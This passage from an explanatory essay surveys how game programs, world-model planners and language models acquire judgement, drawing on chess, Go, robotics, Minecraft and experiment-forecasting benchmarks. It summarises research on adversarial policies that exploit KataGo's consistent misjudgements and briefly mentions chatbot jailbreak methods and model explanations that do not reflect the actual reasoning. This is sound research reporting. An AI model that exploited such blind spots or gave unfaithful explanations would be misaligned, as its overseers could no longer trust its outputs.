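However, its training scores came from Stockfish, an engine that searches. People supplied only the positions. The experiment shows that a network can absorb the results of a huge amount of search and then choose well without searching, but not that it could learn such judgement if nobody had worked out the consequences first. The network was also weaker than Stockfish, with a rating of 2,299 in a tournament between programs, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the speed used to produce the scores.

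The training data also included Stockfish's scores for the moves that players had rejected, another advantage that few human planners have. In a test with a smaller network, training on the scores of all legal moves gave 83.3% accuracy on puzzles, while training only on Stockfish's best move gave 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues found that most of this difference came from the larger number of training examples.

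Ruoss and colleagues call the network's play against people "grandmaster level", a disputable label. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid it for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, noting that nearly all the evidence from games against people comes from fast online play, where ratings are higher than in face-to-face tournaments. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which give human opponents time to calculate.

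Later networks do better. Monroe and colleagues built one that reached 2,374 by choosing a move directly and 2,466 by scoring the position after each legal move, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues. Choosing a move directly also took less than a fiftieth of the computation that the Ruoss network used. The Monroe network also learned from search, using games that Leela had played against itself.

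Language models that reason about chess in words have also improved. In ratings based on games against Stockfish, *CHSM8* (2026) rates one such model, QUEEN, at 2,354 points, close to the 2,403 of the smallest searchless network from Ruoss and colleagues. Another model, C1-4B, had learned to solve chess problems but not to play whole games, and won none of its 1,000 games against Stockfish. Miłosz and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained a strong network further on puzzles alone. It solved more puzzles, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. A test of single, well-chosen decisions can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model carries out a long plan.

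### Good moves that the prior discards

A network that does no explicit search may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of this in Leela's network, whose internal calculations represent later moves in the correct line of play.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's policy network can compute the right move and still output a different one. The network processes a position in a series of layers, and they worked out which move it would have chosen after each one. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move after a middle layer, but its final output was a different, usually quieter move. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those the network failed in this way involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved.

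The researchers then adjusted the network's calculations to weaken its preference for safe play, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously lost. This is good evidence that the preference caused many of the mistakes. In 97% of these cases, Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the chosen move. The generator had thus ranked the winning move too low, while the value estimate was usually right.

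Shannon warned in 1950 that a quick screen would discard moves of this type. The volunteers who stopped thinking about a plan after a large early loss made a similar mistake. The causes may differ, but both are shortcuts that usually work and fail when a good plan requires an early loss.

Further practice does not always recover such moves. Miłosz and colleagues trained another of Leela's networks through self-play without search. Before this training, the network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Training turned some of these near misses into correct answers, but it recovered no solution to which the network had originally given a probability below about 0.05. This kind of training can reward only the moves that the network tries, so a network that starts by giving a good move a very low probability has few chances to correct the error.

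### Superhuman programs in unfamiliar positions

The clearest failures of judgement come from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that researchers trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents lead KataGo into an unusual type of position that it badly misjudges, though they do not play Go well in general. The method worked even when KataGo searched far more than superhuman play requires. It also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it.

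More search could not reliably correct these mistakes, probably because the value network repeated them across similar positions. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of many positions, so unrelated errors tend to cancel out. But if the network misjudges every position of a certain type in the same direction, the average is wrong too.

Poor data coverage is a likely cause. Self-play produces the positions that two similar, strong players reach, so even tens of millions of games may contain very few positions that no strong player would aim for. Human experts have seen far fewer games, yet they can recognise the danger in these positions. Some of their judgement evidently carries over better to unusual positions, perhaps because they can reason from the rules about what is happening to a group of stones.

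KataGo's developers and outside researchers have tried to repair the weakness, but training on games against the hostile opponents did not remove it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including practice from problem positions and a different type of network. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat every defended program. Such a problem should be easier to fix in Go than in many other fields, because the programs are far better than people on average and handling hostile opponents does not require them to play worse against ordinary ones.

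An ordinary opponent would rarely steer a game into these positions, so the failures are weak evidence of how KataGo usually plays. They matter more for a planner that searches a very large number of options for the one with the highest score. Even without an opponent, its search can pick out the options that its judge overrates, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

### Teaching a program's judgement to grandmasters

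AlphaZero's judgement can also exceed what the best human players know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal calculations, including some that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

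AlphaZero cannot explain its moves, so its skill resembles a person's tacit knowledge. The grandmasters learned some of it from examples, much as Polanyi thought a pupil learns from a teacher who cannot state the rule. Chess masters have often learned this way from one another's games, but AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

The study was small, and it showed only that the grandmasters gave better answers on selected positions, not that they went on to win more games. It is still good evidence that a machine can acquire useful judgement that experts lack, and that people can learn at least part of it. Tacit knowledge therefore probably does not come only from human practice.

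### Why the results may not carry over

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had the exact rules of their games, so they could work out what position would follow any sequence of moves. Most planners lack this advantage. A scientist, for example, has no exact simulator for a cell culture. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of each game and matched AlphaZero's strength, but it still trained on games in which the real rules decided the winner.

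The rules also supply a complete list of legal moves. A Go program may give the best move a very low prior probability, but the move is always on the list. Research has no such list, so somebody has to think of the right experiment before anyone can rank it.

The result of a game is also exact and immediate, whereas research results are often slow to arrive and open to dispute.

The largest difference is how quickly and cheaply a machine can practice. Human records gave the network that copied them a large advantage at first, but AlphaGo Zero passed it within 24 hours, after up to 1.6 million games if it played at a steady rate. Running 1.6 million three-month experiments one after another would take a laboratory 400,000 years, and thousands of laboratories working at once would still need decades. Where each trial is slow and expensive, a machine may never get enough practice to do better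 than its human examples, so the quality of those examples matters far more than it did in Go.

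## Planning from recorded data and learned models of the world

A robot arm reaching for a cup and a doctor choosing a treatment both lack the exact rules that a Go program plans with. A machine without such rules can learn a world model from records of past actions and their results, then try out plans in it before acting.

### How a planner uses a world model

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system from Meta that controls robot arms in this way. To choose each movement, it goes through these steps:

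1. It turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into numerical summaries.
2. It proposes 800 random movements of the gripper.
3. For each movement, the world model predicts the summary of the next image.
4. It scores each movement by how close the predicted summary is to the goal's summary.
5. It proposes new movements similar to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds in all.
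6. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The proposals start out random, so nearly all the pruning depends on the world model and the score. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds. Nvidia's Cosmos, a model built to generate video, took four minutes per movement with a tenth as many proposals. The same method can plan several movements at once, but the arm then makes only the first before planning again.

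### How small errors grow, and how search finds the large ones

A world model predicts several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors build up. If each step adds a new error of 1 mm and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 6 mm after 5 steps, 57 mm after 20, and more than a metre after 50. A new camera image removes the accumulated error, which is the main reason for planning again after every movement.

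Searching for a good plan causes a different problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that the planner isn't restricted to actions like those in the records. It therefore often proposes unfamiliar actions, for which the model's predictions can be badly wrong. The planner then tends to choose plans that the model overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

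Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door between two rooms, and the planner refined its plan over 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round. The plan from round 11 solved 56% of the 148 problems, but the plan from round 30 solved only 39%, even though its predicted result was better. After 60 rounds, the plan solved 28%.

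Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The world models' predictions gave little warning of these failures because the planner had selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked successful. None of the scores they tried reliably predicted which plans would fail.

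The researchers traced the failures in the two-room task to a mistake in the records. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both, and the search chose plans that looked good only because of this contradiction. With corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems.

Tian and colleagues also repaired the planner without correcting the data. A small network estimates what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next, and a plan loses points if its actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success from 39% to 76%. But the check brought no significant gain for planners that already worked well, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Finding out which planners need the check requires carrying out their plans, though about 50 problems may be enough.

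### Marking down uncertain predictions

Researchers were working on this problem well before current world models. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) introduced a more realistic set of tests for offline reinforcement learning. Earlier tests had used only records produced by partly trained programs. D4RL added records from other sources, including human demonstrators and hand-designed controllers, and found weaknesses that the earlier tests had missed.

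Two methods from the same year put pessimism into practice. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained several models on the same records. Each model estimates how uncertain its own prediction is, and the method uses the largest of these estimates to reduce the reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, a step with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 counts as 4. A step with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as 6, so the planner prefers it.

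In one test, the recorded data showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. MOPO did better, averaging 2,531 despite the penalty that makes it cautious. A similar method without the penalty scored only 14.

The penalty can also hurt performance. On data that mixed expert and weaker recordings of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Without the penalty, it scored 56, and copying the recorded actions scored 112.

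*MOReL* (2020) uses a stricter rule. If its models' predictions for a step differ by more than a set amount, it treats the result as unknown and penalizes any plan that leads there. It scored 109 on the same mixture of records where MOPO did poorly, so a cautious method can do well on them. On several other tasks, training without safeguards often began well but got worse after a few hundred rounds, while training with the rule stayed stable.

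*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for use with real robots. However, the method works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the models' predictions are wrong. In the two-room task, Tian and colleagues also tried penalising disagreement among five models, which raised success to 61%, compared with 76% for their own check. Models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

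### What the records need to contain

Several recent studies varied the records while keeping the task the same. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 23 datasets. In one experiment, a dot had to move from one room to another, and each method learned from three million recorded steps. The table shows how often three of the methods succeeded, first with good records and then with records in which the dot never went through the door.

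| Method | Good records | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 86% | 8% |
| Planning with a world model | 80% | 34% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

HILP learns a kind of map in which the distance between two situations reflects how many steps apart they are. Its perfect score shows that a method can sometimes fill a gap in its records. But HILP did poorly in mazes whose layouts were not in its records, where planning with a world model worked best. How much a gap matters therefore depends on which situations the method has learned to treat as similar, as in the furnace example from the theory.

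A machine can also do badly with records that seem to contain everything it needs. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs on 31 simulated tasks. One learned by acting, while the other learned from the first's entire record, including its mistakes and successes, but could not act for itself. The second program often learned faster at first but generally ended up worse.

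Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the errors that each program makes. Two programs that start from different random settings come to behave somewhat differently, even with the same data. Acting soon reveals where a program's own predictions are too optimistic, because the program goes there and gets a poor result. The other program's predictions may be too optimistic about places that the acting program had little reason to visit. In one maze, a typical point on the acting program's route appeared 650 times in the records, while a typical point on the other program's route appeared about 55 times.

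This is good evidence that a learner gains something from its own practice that it does not gain from another learner's experience. But the learner may not need much practice. One program first learned from records, then gathered new data where its predictions were poor. It matched the acting program even though the new data amounted to only 6% of the original records.

Adding varied records also helped, while expert demonstrations alone were not enough. Other studies support this. In *Planning as Descent* (2025), a planner that learned from noisy, varied behaviour found shorter routes to its goals than one that learned from expert behaviour. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two world models for robots. Each learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations and a different set of 1,000 attempts, including failures. The model trained on attempts by an earlier version of the robot's policy,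 which tried a wider range of actions, predicted better at every distance ahead.

The quality of the recorded data still matters. In those 2020 stability tests, the same method scored 1,001 on a walking task when given a million steps of purely random behaviour, compared with 3,663 when given the same number of steps from a partly trained program. Random behaviour seldom reaches the situations that a good plan needs. The most useful records seem to include both competent attempts and plenty of variation and failure.

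### Controlling robots after watching video

Robot data are expensive to collect, but video is plentiful. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict a summary of what was missing. Video does not record the commands a robot would need to reproduce what it shows, so they then trained a second part of the system on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which included the arm's movements.

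They then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. The table compares it with Octo, a model that learned to copy recorded actions from over a million robot recordings. Each figure is an average over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
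| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The results are impressive for a system with no practice in either laboratory, but they are rough. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though picking it up requires grasping it. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

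For the pick-and-place tasks, people also gave the system images of two intermediate stages, one with the gripper holding the object and one with the object near its destination, so they had already worked out the outline of the plan.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) showed that a planner does much better when it is given images of intermediate stages from an expert's run. It tested a planner that used a later version of V-JEPA 2 on 16 simulated robot tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. Given only an image of the finished task and looking five steps ahead, the planner succeeded 23% of the time without new observations and 30% when it planned again after every step. Looking 30 steps ahead with the same amount of computation, it succeeded 47% of the time. With images from an expert's run, each showing a stage five steps away, it succeeded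 76% of the time.

The weakness was in how the planner scored plans, and better predictions would not have fixed it. A predictor 81 times larger did not help the planner plan any further ahead. Even with the real simulator in place of the world model, success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% at twenty steps. The planner scored a plan as good if it brought the scene closer to the goal, but a robot sometimes has to move away from the goal first, for example to get its gripper into position. Chess sacrifices pose a similar difficulty. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, this robot planner had no learned estimate of which positions lead to success.

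Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model only to judge proposed actions. A separate model, π0, which turns images and instructions into actions, proposed eight options at each step, and the world model chose among them using the expert's intermediate images. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar ones. On seven of the main tasks, the world model achieved 82% of the improvement that the exact simulator would have given. Success stayed near zero with new kinds of object or movement, because π0 rarely proposed anything useful.

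### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set a longer task: finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded together with the players' actions. It learned a world model and practised inside it, without ever playing the real game during training. It was penalised for departing too far from the players' behaviour.

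In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Gemma 3, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after further training to copy the players. Practising inside the world model helped most with the hardest stages. As with V-JEPA 2, people supplied the outline of the plan, here a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to diamonds.

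A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall, but the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. Flaws like these may help explain why success fell so steeply over a long task.

Hafner and colleagues then tested how much of the footage needs a record of the players' actions. They trained models on all the video but gave them the actions for only part of it. They measured how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained with no recorded actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the models scored 53% on one similarity measure and 75% on another. With 100 hours, they scored 85% and 100%.

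In another test, the model received actions only from the game's ordinary world. For two other worlds that look very different, it had only video, but it still scored 76% and 80% there. In an earlier experiment, a model trained without video of one of these worlds made poor predictions about it. The models could apply what they had learned about actions to a new world only when their training included video of that world.

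These tests measured predicted images, not success in the game. The program that found diamonds had the actions for all 2,541 hours, so the tests do not show that 100 hours would have been enough to find diamonds.

### Can video supply the experience that text lacks?

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 both support the view that video contains much of what a machine needs to know about the physical world. Video can show that cups fall when a gripper opens too soon, even if nobody has written this down. Both models learned much of this knowledge without recorded actions, then used a fairly small amount of data to connect it to a particular robot or keyboard. If this holds elsewhere, a machine could pick up some of the tacit knowledge in skilled work by watching.

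A camera does not measure touch, force, weight or temperature. Some of these leave visible traces, as when a person leans back while lifting a heavy box or a soft fruit dents under a thumb. But two sealed boxes of different weights can look the same before anyone lifts them, and a video may not show how firmly a technician is holding a thin glass tube.

V-JEPA 2's results are consistent with this limit. It received only camera images and the position of the arm and gripper. It succeeded every time at reaching a position, but grasped the cup in 65% of trials and the box in only 25%. Assran and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise movements, such as missing the rim of the cup or not opening the gripper wide enough. They did not test a version with touch sensors, so the lower grasping rates may be due more to inaccurate movement than to missing information about force.

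Another hint is that Tian and colleagues' check worked well in tasks where actions are simply movements, which successive images can reveal, but raised success only from 37% to 41% in a task where the actions were turning forces on a simulated arm's joints.

A machine that only judges plans needs facts about such skills, for example how often technicians tear a certain tissue, but it does not need the skills themselves. To learn how often a procedure fails, it would need records that include the failures, not just film of successful attempts.

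## Forecasting tests: can models predict which experiment will work?

A world model predicts the result of one small action at a time. A language model can also try to predict the result of a whole experiment from a written description. In a forecasting test, the model tries to predict the results of experiments that researchers have already run, without seeing those results.

### From neuroscience to other sciences

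In BrainBench, an early forecasting test from 2024, judges had to tell the summary of a published neuroscience paper from a copy in which a language model had altered the results. Language models did better than human experts. But in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) call the task easy, because even a small model scored above 80% after extra training. Both versions also contained results, which a scientist choosing an experiment doesn't have, so a judge could sometimes pick the original because it read more consistently.

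Similar tests followed in other sciences. Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that the models overestimated effect sizes.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, covering physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote 405 questions based on papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and measurements, then asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a short written answer or a number. Without web search, 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Other experts, answering questions in their own sub-fields, scored about 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those alone could score up to 13%.

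The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. They got about 5% of questions right when they rated the answer as impossible to predict without an experiment, and about 80% when they rated it as very feasible to predict. The models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. An expert can therefore discard a plan when its failure is predictable and ask for a trial when it isn't, whereas these models would have discarded good and bad plans with equal confidence.

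The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the weakness may not extend to every field. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that a model comparing machine-learning programs was right more often when its reported confidence was higher.

### Learning from which ideas won

Many forecasting tests concern AI research, where researchers compare methods on benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The judge had to pick the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

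The test presented each pair to the model in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Random guessing scores 25% if the model guesses again for each order, and 50% if it keeps its first guess. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a program that searched for related papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%.

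The training data showed which idea had won but not why. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using explanations it had generated itself, it scored only 48%. They suspect that these explanations were mostly unsound. The model trained on outcomes alone evidently learned something it could not put into words, as we would expect if models can inherit experience from records. It learned from measured results, so it did not have to copy experts' mistakes.

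Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing, while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is seven pairs, so its true size is very uncertain.

Taking only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60%. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would get about 69% right on average.

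The two sides also had unequal preparation. The system was trained on 6,000 outcomes and could look up papers, whereas the researchers had no such training and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The result shows that training on outcomes can beat ordinary professional experience at this task, but not how well researchers would do after similar practice. Still, it is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, which include feedback on past judgments, because researchers rarely learn how the projects they rejected would have turned out.

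Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. The researchers then used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they could test, accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. The system relies on such clues somewhat, but they do not explain most of its success.

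Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, achieved similar accuracy on their own test with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Each pair is compared on a single benchmark, so an idea can win one comparison and lose another. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, scored at most 25% before training, about the level of random guessing. After training, it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training.

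The newer idea won in 55% of these pairs and the older idea in 21%, and in the rest both ideas dated from the same year. Always choosing the newer idea, and guessing when the years match, would score about 67%, more than GPT-5. The trained model had no dates to read, but a method's age is often clear from the method itself. The model was right in 85% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 70% of those that the older idea won, so it had learned more than this rule.

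Mule and colleagues also trained versions that generate explanations for their answers. One began generating explanations that called an idea better because it was "more recent", although neither description gave a date. Another stopped generating explanations and still scored 72.7%. A model's explanation may therefore reveal little about how it reached its judgement.

The skill carried over only partly to other fields. On leaderboards outside language processing, the Qwen3 model that scored 77.1% dropped to 46%, level with GPT-5. Those pairs were probably harder, since GPT-5 also fell by 15 points, but the trained model fell by 31. This supports Sourbut's claim that much research taste is specific to a field.

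### Memorised answers and missing failures

Wen and colleagues used dates to reduce the risk that a model would recall results instead of predicting them, but this doesn't work for later models trained on the same papers. Mule and colleagues did not separate their main training and test pairs by date. They argue that their models are unlikely to have relied on memory, because each answer depends on a comparison within a leaderboard and because models that had not been fine-tuned did badly. The second argument is weak, since fine-tuning could teach a model to use results it had already read. On 52 pairs from 2025, which are much less likely to have leaked, one of their fine-tuned models got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25.

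Published papers also leave out many of the failed ideas that a planner would have to reject. To address both problems, Wen and colleagues tested their system on unpublished ideas. A language model proposed about half of them, and researchers proposed the rest. Other researchers then carried out each project, which took 103 hours on average. The system predicted 21 of 33 outcomes correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each prediction was a choice between a new idea and an established method, so the score would be more informative if compared with that of a rule that always chose the established method.

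### Experiments invented for the test

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 invented experiments instead of published results. Each question describes a small artificial dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, and asks which recipe will perform best on new data. The researchers trained every network ten times from different random starts, and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two.

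In some questions, the recipes differ only in architecture (the layout of the network). In others, they differ only in the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training). In the rest, they can differ in both.

| Judge | All questions | Architecture only | Optimiser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 58% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.0% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.2% | 38% | 84% |
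| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 52% | 70% |
| Best of ten researchers | 66.0% | 64% | 75% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33% | 33% |

The ten researchers averaged 51%. Each answered only 50 questions, so the best of their ten scores was probably partly luck. The best researcher got 14 of the 22 architecture questions right, which is clearly ahead of GPT-6 Astra but not clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5. The problems were small and artificial, unlike most researchers' daily work, though the models had no direct experience of them either.

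Studies of human judgement suggest comparing any judge with a simple formula. In this test, a standard statistical formula that used 87 facts about each question scored 74.2% after being fitted to the outcomes of similar questions. A short decision tree that a person could follow by hand scored 61.8%. Much of what looks like intuition here could therefore come from consistently applying a few facts, such as how far each optimiser will move the weights in the time allowed.

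The best recipe can also depend on the dataset. To test whether models account for this, Ren and colleagues found 52 cases in which the same three recipes were tried on two datasets and a different one won on each. A judge that ignored the dataset would choose the same recipe both times, so it could be right at most half the time. Four strong models scored between 46% and 50%, and changed their choice in only 6% to 23% of the cases. In other cases, where the same recipe won on both datasets, models scored 81% to 95%.

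These reversals were rare under the strict rules of the test, so ignoring the data does little harm on average. But the models would repeatedly reject a good plan whose value depended on something unusual about the data. KataGo's errors in unfamiliar Go positions were also rare in normal play but highly consistent. People may have the same weakness, but the researchers' questions came from the main set and did not test for it.

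### More thinking or more past results

If reasoning can replace experience, models should forecast better when they think for longer. Ren and colleagues found no clear gain. The models wrote much longer analyses but usually reached the same answer. The test used only 50 questions, too few to detect a difference smaller than about seven percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues did find a gain with newer models. They had AI systems propose 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, then run them. Half the proposals aimed to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models predicted the new score for each change, and 269 changes had usable results. The main measure was R², which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to results and 1 when the two, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line.

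The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. The three strongest models all improved with more reasoning, but the two weakest did not. Every model underestimated large changes, the opposite of the error in social science. Each change was tested only once, so some apparent mistakes may be due to random variation in the results.

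Other tests also show modest gains from reasoning. GPT-5's score on the leaderboard pairs rose from 58% to 61% when it reasoned more. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, a model scored 61% when it reasoned before answering and 56% when it answered directly.

Information from similar past experiments can improve a model's predictions more than letting it work as an agent. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the related task of predicting the rest of a training run from its settings and its first 20%, using 682 real runs. Two models worked as agents with files, code and in some cases a literature search. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer, and accuracy improved clearly for only one model on one type of run. But when GPT-5.6 Sol saw three similar past runs in full, its average error fell by 39%.

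Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect on 600 pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 42% alone, 39% with the abstracts of related papers, and 53% with summaries of the full papers. In SciPredict, facts that experts selected from earlier studies raised accuracy by about three points, while the models' own background notes usually lowered it.

Like the nurses' signs of infection, some of this experience can be written down, and in very few words. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer new questions, propose general rules and track which rules led to correct answers. One rule was that in short training runs, the optimiser that moves the weights furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. GPT-4o's score rose from 53% to 68% when it was given 20 such rules. Claude Opus 5 did not improve consistently with the rules, probably because it had already learned most of what they contained.

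Zhao and colleagues also showed that models can predict the effect of a code change before it appears. In one set of runs, the change took effect only after the part of the run that the models saw. Two models correctly predicted the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. However, every pair involved the same code change, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36 independent ones.

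The models were much worse at spotting runs that would later fail, and no method gave reliable early warning. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers seldom write up failures, so models have few to learn from. The early measurements may also contain too little information for any model or person to predict failure.

### What this accuracy buys

A judge that picks the better of two plans 64% of the time can still help a planner who uses it repeatedly. Suppose eight plans compete in a knock-out tournament decided by this judge. The best plan has to win three rounds, which it does with probability 0.64³, or about 26%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, the probability is 46%.

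This assumes that the judge's mistakes in different rounds are unrelated. Ren and colleagues' results suggest a different pattern. They varied the number of options from two to ten and found that accuracy with k options was close to

acc(k) = a + (1 − a)/k.

In this formula, the judge knows the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses on the rest. A score of 76% with three options gives 0.76 = a + (1 − a)/3, so a = 0.64. The same judge should score 82% with two options and about 68% with ten. The best researcher's 66% gives a = 0.49, and the researchers' average of 51% gives about 0.27.

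For a judge that is right on 64% of pairs, a is 0.28, and the formula gives it a 37% chance of finding the best of eight plans. The tournament calculation gave 26%. The higher figure applies when one plan is clearly best and the judge either recognises it or doesn't. Ren and colleagues kept only questions with clear winners, so their formula may give too high a figure for ordinary choices.

Zheng and colleagues' results are closer to the lower estimate. Their model compared AI-written programs for 26 machine-learning tasks. It picked the better of two programs 61.3% of the time, the best of four 35% and the best of five 31%. For four programs, two knock-out rounds would give 0.613², or 38%, while Ren and colleagues' formula would give 42%.

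Bansal and colleagues instead estimate how good the chosen plan is, using a model in which both forecasts and results follow normal distributions. In this model, the idea a judge ranks highest has, on average, √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. In the earlier theoretical example, a judge whose errors were as large as the real differences between plans captured about the same share. Under the same assumptions, a judge who is right on 64% of pairs has an R² of about 0.18 and captures about 43% of the advantage.

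People can also use forecasts to choose which plans to test. Suppose a judge picks the better of two plans 64% of the time, and it cuts eight plans to four by comparing them in pairs. The best plan then has a 64% chance of surviving, compared with 50% if the cut were random. If it survives, trials can find it among the four. Halving the list brings only a small benefit, so forecasts help most when there are many more plans than anyone can test.

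Zheng and colleagues ran each program and scored it on data held back from training. The higher-scoring program in a pair did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. Their model's predictions were right 61.5% of the time over the whole set of 18,438 pairs. The model therefore had about half the advantage over guessing that running the programs gave, and it took seconds instead of hours.

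They then built a program that proposes ten changes at a time and uses the model's forecasts to choose one to run. On five scientific tasks, it matched the peak performance of an otherwise similar program in about a sixth of the time, and its final results were 6% better on average.

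## Tests against expert opinion and the record of past decisions

A forecasting test needs experiments with measured results. Many research choices will have no such result for years, and some never will. For example, nobody can measure how much a piece of AI safety work reduced a risk. Researchers therefore also test models against people's preferences. Some ask experts to judge proposals, and others use the record of what journals published and scientists cited. The record is large and inexpensive to use, and may contain tacit knowledge. But a model that correctly disagrees with the experts gets no credit, and a model can score well by reproducing their prejudices.

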